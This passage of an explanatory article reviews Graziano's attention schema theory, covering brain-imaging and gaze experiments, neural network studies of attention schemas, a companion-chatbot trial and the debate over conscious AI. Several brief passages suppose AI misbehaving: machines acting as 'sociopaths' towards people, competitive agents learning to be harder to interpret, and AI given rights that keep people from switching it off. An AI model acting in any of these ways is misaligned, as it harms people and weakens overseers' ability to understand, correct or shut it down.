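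The design cleverly uses each person's social judgements to choose where to disrupt that person's vision. But the groups were small, and Kelly and colleagues did not report a direct test of whether the two spots differed. A significant result at one spot and a non-significant result at the other do not establish a difference. The volunteers also took longer over the conflicting cues (1.68 seconds on average, against 1.41), so some of the brain activity may have reflected general difficulty. Finally, a person who misses a dot may have lost attention to it rather than awareness of it.

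In *Cortical networks involved in visual awareness independent of visual attention* (2016), Webb, Igelström, Schurger and Graziano tried to separate awareness from attention. They scanned people in two conditions where a stimulus drew a similar amount of attention, but people were aware of it in only one. Awareness was associated with activity in networks that overlap the temporoparietal junction. Morales and colleagues responded that the experiment had not fully equalised attention, so the activity might reflect attention instead. In *The temporoparietal junction and awareness* (2018), Graziano agreed that attention behaves differently with and without awareness. He argued that its level can still be roughly equated, and that any remaining imbalance probably does not explain the result. His cautious conclusion seems right, but if awareness always changes how attention behaves, no experiment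 of this kind can isolate awareness completely.

In a later scanning study, *Temporo-parietal cortex involved in modeling one's own and others' attention* (2021), Guterstam, Bio and colleagues had people read stories in which an object caught someone's attention or the person chose to attend to it. That person was either the reader or someone else. From activity in the left temporoparietal junction, the researchers could tell both which kind of attention a story described and whom it was about. This supports the idea that people represent attention as more than the direction of someone's eyes. However, the fact that researchers can read this information from a brain region does not show that the brain uses it.

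Graziano now treats the model's location as secondary. In 2024 he still favoured the temporoparietal junction, but he wrote that the model could lie elsewhere or be spread across many areas. A negative result at the junction would therefore count against his proposed location without counting against the theory.

### Attention without awareness

The body schema suggests a test that does not depend on location. Someone without a good model of their arm can still move it, but the arm wobbles, is slow to leave an unwanted position and is easy to push off course. If awareness is the brain's model of attention, then attention to something a person is unaware of should have similar faults.

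Webb, Kean and Graziano, in *Effects of Awareness on the Control of Attention* (2016), tested all three predictions. In the first experiment, 75 people saw a white spot for about 50 milliseconds to the left or right of where they were looking. A ring then appeared around its location. When the ring followed immediately, it usually hid the spot, and people reported seeing the spot on 30 percent of trials, compared with 80 percent when the ring came 50 milliseconds later. A tilted line then appeared on one side. People judge the line faster if they are already attending to that side, so the difference in speed between the two sides shows how much attention the spot drew.

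Unseen spots still drew attention, but less steadily. Attention did not vary significantly between 165 and 590 milliseconds after the spot appeared when people could see it, but rose and fell when they could not. At 270 milliseconds, attention was stronger for unseen spots than for seen ones.

In the second experiment, another 75 people did the same task but weren't asked about the spot, so they had no reason to keep attending to it. When the timing let them see the spot, they shifted attention away from it, and at 485 milliseconds they were slower to respond on that side, an effect called inhibition of return. When the timing hid the spot, attention only faded. A third experiment, with 26 people, used very faint dots and measured attention just 50 milliseconds after they appeared. A dot's contrast affected attention more when people had not seen the dot (p = 0.03).

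Webb and colleagues considered a simpler explanation, that people who are aware of something can decide how much attention to give it. They thought this might fit the first experiment but not the others, because inhibition of return is usually automatic and 50 milliseconds is too short for a decision. Another possibility is that some stimuli produce a stronger signal in the brain, which makes them easier to see and makes attention to them easier to control. The researchers found no overall increase in attention with awareness, so a simple version of this explanation fails. A more complicated version might still be right, because in the first two experiments the seen and unseen spots also differed in the timing of the ring. Webb and colleagues write that the theory's three predictions could have failed, but that their success does not prove the theory.

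Wilterson and colleagues continued this work in 2020, and in 2021 Andrew Wilterson, Graziano and three others added brain scanning. They used a visual cue that helped to predict where a target would appear, although the participants did not realise this. When people were aware of the cue, they gradually learned to shift their attention to the right place. When they were unaware of it, the cue still drew their attention, but they could not use it to find the target. Activity in the right temporoparietal junction was related to the cue's effect on attention when people were aware of the cue, but not measurably when they were unaware of it. This time the researchers compared the two directly and found a significant difference. They concluded that the region takes part when awareness helps to control attention, but scanning can't show that it is necessary, and some of its activity may have come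 simply from seeing the cue.

### Gaze as a beam

Graziano's group has also looked for signs that people's model of attention is physically wrong, as a caricature should be. For *Implicit model of other people's visual attention as an invisible, force-carrying beam* (2018), Guterstam, Kean and colleagues asked people online to judge how far a paper tube could tilt before it fell over. A man's face looked at the tube from one side. If people unconsciously treat gaze as a gentle push, they should think the tube can lean further towards the face, because the push would help hold it up.

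The 147 people in the analysis did so, by an average of 0.64 degrees (p = 0.006). A real force with this effect would be about a hundredth of a newton, about as strong as a barely noticeable breeze. When the man wore a blindfold, the difference was 0.15 degrees and not significant. No participant guessed what the experiment was about. In a larger survey, only 34 of 656 people said that vision involves something leaving the eyes. The bias remained when the researchers excluded the tilt-task participants who held this belief.

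Three smaller laboratory experiments tested other explanations. The bias appeared again in 25 people when the face looked at the tube, but not when it looked away. In another experiment, it appeared in 15 people who believed the man was looking at the tube, but not in 15 who saw the same picture and believed he was looking past it at the wall. It was also absent in 17 people who believed the tubes were heavy concrete, which a faint push could not hold up. An ordinary visual illusion of tilt should not depend on what people believe about the tube or the man's gaze. Guterstam and colleagues did not entirely rule out such an illusion, however, and a missing effect in groups this small is weak evidence.

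Even if people do model gaze as a beam, this concerns how they understand others. It makes it more believable that the brain uses a simplified model of attention, but it does not show that people's own awareness comes from one.

In 2020 Guterstam and Graziano reported that the beam also involves the brain's system for seeing motion. According to the British Psychological Society, brain scans showed that watching someone gaze at an object activates motion-sensitive regions in much the same pattern as real movement. Sceptics suggested that participants might be imagining the person reaching for the object. Görner and colleagues criticised the work in the journal that had published it. Guterstam and Graziano stood by their interpretation in a reply that Graziano lists as "Encoding gaze as implied motion".

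Later that year the two of them tested whether the motion signal affects how people judge attention. They hid motion too faint to notice in the background of a picture, flowing from a face towards an object. Participants then judged that the person in the picture was paying more attention to the object. Motion in the opposite direction did not have this effect. The hidden motion also did not change judgements about the person's actions, which is some evidence against the idea that participants were only imagining the person reaching for the object.

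## Artificial agents, chatbot users and his views on conscious machines

If awareness is a model that the brain keeps of its own attention, engineers should be able to give a machine something similar. Graziano has said since at least 2014 that this is possible. He also argues that engineers should do it, because he expects machines without consciousness to treat people badly. His laboratory has done related research, including experiments on small neural networks and studies of people who use chatbots.

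### Forecasts and warnings

Graziano told Bernstein around 2014 that a talented and well-funded team of programmers could build a conscious computer in about a decade. The computer would have to select information and control its actions as a brain does through attention. It would also need models that predict patterns of attention in itself and in other people, and it would have to link those models to what it knew about itself and them. The decade has passed, and Graziano does not think existing systems fully qualify. His forecast is still hard to call wrong, because it assumed that someone would fund the attempt.

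Graziano wrote more urgently in January 2023, in an essay for *The Wall Street Journal* soon after the release of ChatGPT. In the passages Futurism quoted, he described consciousness as "part of the tool kit that evolution gave us" for empathy and social life, and wrote that people without it "would necessarily be sociopaths". He thought the chatbots of the time were essentially toys. But he expected machines without consciousness to become dangerous once they could make important decisions, and warned of a possible crisis "in a year or five years".

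In the essay, Graziano also proposed reversing the usual Turing test, in which a person tries to tell whether they are talking to a machine. In his version, the computer has to work out whether it is talking to a person or to another computer. He reasoned that a conscious machine would understand how conscious minds interact. However, the test seems too easy to pass without that understanding, because a program could learn to spot statistical patterns in machine-written text.

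According to PRISM's summary of its 2026 interview with Graziano, he thinks the large language models behind today's chatbots have some pieces of consciousness, particularly at the level of concepts, but lack the stable, automatic self-models that people have. He still thinks that developers are building sociopathic machines, and he considers conscious AI safer than "zombie AI".

*From cacophony to hierarchy* illustrates what he thinks is missing with the example of an AI system that, when asked what it is, answers that it feels like a mind focusing on the user's words. If the system has a model of its own attention and bases its answer on that model, then on Graziano's theory the answer is true in the same sense as a person's would be. But a language model could also produce that sentence because people have written many like it. Researchers would have to look inside the system to tell which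 has happened.

### Early networks with an attention schema

In 2021 Andrew Wilterson and Graziano built an artificial agent that had to control its visual attention. It performed much better with a model of that attention than without one. *Artificial Intelligence as an Opportunity for the Science of Consciousness* (2025) points out that the experiment supports the claim that an attention schema is useful for control but does not test anything about subjective experience. The study had little influence on machine learning because its attention mechanism was not one that engineers commonly used.

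Later studies used transformers, the type of network behind most chatbots. A transformer calculates how much each part of its input should influence the processing of the other parts. Engineers call this attention, and although it differs greatly from attention in the brain, both give some information more influence than the rest.

In *Attention Schema in Neural Agents* (2023), Liu, Bolotta and colleagues, including the neural network pioneer Yoshua Bengio, tested whether an attention schema helps artificial agents cooperate. The agents played simple games together, such as keeping away from wandering ghosts or cleaning a maze. The researchers compared five ways of connecting attention to a second network that might control it. In the version closest to Graziano's theory, the second network learned to predict the agent's attention and could switch off some of the attention scores. This version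 earned the highest rewards, but the researchers called the results preliminary and the advantage marginal.

### Judging another network's attention

The most direct test from Graziano's own laboratory is *Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks*, by Farrell, Ziman and Graziano (2024). They adapted the design from Liu's group and first trained networks to sort photographs into two categories, such as golf balls and garbage trucks. Half of the network designs they compared had an attention schema. For these networks, 95 percent of the training signal came from sorting the photographs and 5 percent from predicting their own attention.

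The researchers then froze each network except for its final layers and gave it a new task. It received a record of another network's attention and had to learn whether the record was genuine or scrambled. Guessing would give 50 percent correct. The average accuracy depended on which of the two networks had a schema:

| | Judged network has a schema | Judged network has no schema |
|---|---|---|
| **Judging network has a schema** | 80.9% | 54.6% |
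| **Judging network has no schema** | 70.6% | 52.8% |

Having a schema made a network much easier for other networks to judge, but improved its own judgments mainly when the network it judged also had one. Adding a schema to the judged network raised accuracy by 18 points when the judge had none and by 26 points when the judge had one. Adding a schema to the judge raised accuracy by 10 points when the judged network had one, but by only about 2 points when it did not.

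Farrell and colleagues suggest that a network trained to predict itself learns to make its own activity simpler and more regular. They cite another 2024 study, co-authored by Graziano, in which networks that learned to predict their own inner activity became simpler and used their parameters more efficiently. But the schema networks could also switch off some of their attention scores. This left a sparser pattern, which may be easier to tell from a scrambled one. Since the control networks had neither the self-prediction nor the switches, the comparison can't separate the effects of the two.

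The schema did not make the networks better at sorting photographs. Farrell and colleagues also retrained networks on a second set of photographs to test whether a schema helps with learning any new task, and again found no significant difference. They concluded that the benefit is specific to attention. However, they calculated that this test had only about an 11 percent chance of detecting a difference of the size they observed, so it is weak evidence that there was no difference.

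### Colouring a picture together

The last experiment tested cooperation. Two networks coloured the same picture over many turns, each choosing its pixels without knowing what its partner was about to choose. They shared a reward, which rose with the number of newly coloured pixels and fell if both had chosen the same ones:

reward = (0.5 × new pixels) ÷ (1 + 1.7 × overlapping pixels)

Suppose the pair colours 8 new pixels with no overlap. The reward is 0.5 × 8 = 4. If one pixel overlaps, the reward drops to 4 ÷ 2.7, or about 1.5. A pair that colours only 4 new pixels without overlap gets 2, which is more than the first pair gets after a single overlap. Colouring many pixels is therefore worthwhile only if each network can predict where the other will go.

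Pairs in which both networks had a schema earned an average reward of 2.04, about 16 percent more than the 1.76 earned by pairs without a schema. Mixed pairs earned 1.91. Overlap differed less, averaging 54.5 pixels in pairs where both networks had a schema and 57.8 in pairs without one.

In the mixed pairs, the network with the schema ended up colouring few pixels, while its ordinary partner coloured more and more. Farrell and colleagues infer that the ordinary network had learned to predict its partner, but not vice versa. This fits the first experiment, where a schema mainly made a network easier to interpret. But a network can also easily avoid a partner that colours few pixels, even without predicting where those pixels will be.

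Other researchers have since used attention schemas to improve transformers. Saxena, Jurado Ruiz and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Schema-based Attention Control (ASAC)*, added a module that compresses a transformer's attention scores into a limited set of stored patterns and reconstructs the scores from them. They report more accurate image classification, faster learning and better performance on noisy or unfamiliar images. Farrell's group had found no such general improvement, so the benefit may depend on the schema's design. Saxena and colleagues think the compression helps the network tolerate noise, which would make the technique useful whether or not it relates to awareness.

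### Companion chatbots

Graziano and Rose Guingrich, a Princeton psychology researcher, have also studied how people respond to machines that seem to have minds. They focus on chatbots designed for companionship. They hypothesize that people who see a chatbot as having humanlike experience use the same mental processes with it as with other people, so habits from one kind of relationship carry over to the other.

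In an earlier survey by Guingrich and Graziano, users of companion chatbots described benefits to their social lives. The survey also included non-users, and in both groups, people who saw the chatbot as more humanlike thought a relationship with it would affect their social lives more. In the interview with PRISM, Graziano discussed the finding that most heavy users report positive effects on their relationships with people.

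Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, then randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least ten minutes a day for 21 days either talking to Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games such as Wordle. Of these, 155 finished. The chatbot had no significant overall effect on loneliness or social health, which the researchers measured with questions about belonging and satisfaction with relationships. The chatbot group also did not report a significantly larger effect on their social lives than the word-game group. Chatbot users expressed a stronger wish for company and support after one and two weeks, but this difference had disappeared by the end.

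Within the chatbot group, people who wanted more social contact at the start tended to see the chatbot as more humanlike (a correlation of 0.40). Those who saw it as more humanlike reported a larger, usually positive, effect on their relationships (0.52), but their scores for social health did not follow the same pattern. The experiment did not randomly assign how humanlike the chatbot seemed, so it can't show that this perception caused the reported effects. A similar but weaker correlation appeared among people who had only played word games (0.33), which suggests that some participants gave higher ratings to everything.

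The survey and trial results can differ without either being wrong. People who use a companion chatbot for months have chosen it, while those who found it useless or upsetting have probably stopped. A survey of current users therefore overrepresents satisfied ones. The trial avoided this problem by choosing at random who would use the chatbot, but its participants had not sought one out, and they used it for only three weeks. With fewer than 80 people in each group, it could also have missed a small effect.

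The two studies also asked different questions. The survey asked users whether a chatbot had helped their relationships, which they may misjudge. The trial did not depend on that judgement, because it asked participants how their relationships were going and compared their answers with those of a control group. It is therefore better evidence of what happens when an average volunteer starts to use a chatbot, while the survey is better evidence of what committed users believe. Neither supports a general claim that companion chatbots improve people's social lives.

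### From a predictable partner to a prosocial machine

The chatbot studies concern machines that people perceive as conscious and do not show how a conscious machine would behave. The evidence for Graziano's safety argument therefore comes mainly from the network experiments. These support part of the argument, since a machine that is easier to predict should be easier to work with and perhaps easier to supervise. However, the judges in Farrell's first experiment were other networks, trained on more than a thousand labelled examples. It is still unknown whether people would also find such a machine easier to understand.

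The colouring game also gave both networks the same reward, so neither could gain at the other's expense. The experiment shows that a schema can help two agents coordinate when they already share a goal, but Graziano's warning about sociopaths concerns what goals a machine will have. A better test would let one agent gain by cheating the other and check whether agents with a schema cheat less.

There are reasons to doubt that they would. An accurate model of another person's attention can help a pickpocket as well as a friend. Farrell and colleagues write that being easy to understand is probably a disadvantage in competition, so an agent in a competitive setting might learn to be harder to understand.

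Graziano calls consciousness part of a tool kit, so he could reply that he never said it guarantees good behaviour. Human sociopaths are presumably conscious too. He claims that a machine without consciousness lacks something it needs to be prosocial, but the pairs without a schema also cooperated, only less well. The results fit the weaker claim that a schema is one useful component of a cooperative machine.

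His views on emotion create a further difficulty. According to PRISM's summary, he thinks that current language models almost certainly lack genuine emotions because they have no autonomic nervous system, which controls functions such as heart rate. This follows the psychologist William James's idea that people feel sad partly because they notice themselves crying. If Graziano is right, adding an attention schema to a language model would help it understand other minds without giving it any feeling for them, which seems rather like the sociopathic machine he wants to avoid.

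AE Studio, a technology company, helped to fund the experiments by Farrell's group and has promoted the conclusions of this research. In *What's Consciousness?*, the company describes testing hypotheses about conscious experience with Graziano and says that their work together led in part to his *Wall Street Journal* essay. It also calls research on prosocial AI extremely promising. Farrell's group has published its data and code, so others can check the results, but replication by a laboratory with no stake in the idea would be valuable.

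### Objections to building conscious machines

Many researchers doubt that such a machine could be conscious. In his January 2026 essay *The Mythology Of Conscious AI*, the neuroscientist Anil Seth rejects computational functionalism, the view that running the right computation is enough for consciousness (Seth, 2026). The same program can run on different computers because software is separate from hardware, but Seth argues that brains allow no such separation. For example, some neurons apparently fire to clear waste products from their own metabolism, so a silicon part that did everything they do would also need a metabolism.

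Seth also thinks that being alive probably matters for consciousness, although he admits he has no conclusive argument for this. If he is right, a machine could meet all three of Graziano's requirements and still experience nothing. The network results would still hold, since they concern how well agents perform. Engineers could pursue predictable machines without describing them as conscious.

Later in 2026, Seth, the philosopher Ned Block and the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi argued in *Nature* that AI running on silicon is unlikely ever to be conscious, however intelligent it becomes. They want researchers to assume by default that AI is not conscious and to treat it accordingly. The neuroscientist Kevin Mitchell agrees with them about current systems, but in *Could AI become conscious?* (2026) he calls their claim about future ones a stretch. He points out that they name several biological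 features, such as metabolism and electromagnetic fields, that might be essential, but offer little evidence that any of them is.

The cognitive neuroscientist Steve Fleming objects to how they separate intelligence from consciousness. Fleming (2026) explains in *Unconscious by default?* that they define intelligence so broadly that it covers performing any function. Any ability that scientists could measure in a machine would then count as intelligence, and no experiment could provide evidence of consciousness. This would rule out an attention schema before anyone had tested it. Fleming prefers to treat it as an empirical question whether functions linked to consciousness in people, such as monitoring one's own thoughts, depend on biology. This approach leaves room for Graziano's theory but does not favour it over its rivals.

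Experts more generally are divided over conscious AI. In a 2026 draft of *AI and Consciousness*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel writes that a mainstream view among leading experts gives conscious AI a substantial probability in the near term. He also lists prominent sceptics, including Seth and Block, who think it is far off, if it is possible at all.

Even someone who accepts Graziano's theory might not want to build a conscious machine. In a May 2023 essay in Nautilus, Seth argued that nobody should try to create machine consciousness, because people would be responsible for the welfare of whatever they made. In his 2026 essay, he added that if people give AI systems rights, they may be unable to switch them off, even when the systems act against human interests. Graziano's safety argument has to outweigh these concerns, and the experiments so far have measured neither the safety benefit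 he claims nor the harms Seth describes.

Graziano believes that the lack of genuine emotion changes the moral question but does not remove it. Fleming suggests that moral status might depend on features of living things, such as their frailty and their need to sustain themselves, rather than on the psychological functions people associate with consciousness. On that view, a machine could have an attention schema without any claim to protection. This would make Graziano's proposal easier to defend against Seth's welfare objection, but the proposal would still need evidence that the schema makes a machine behave better towards people.
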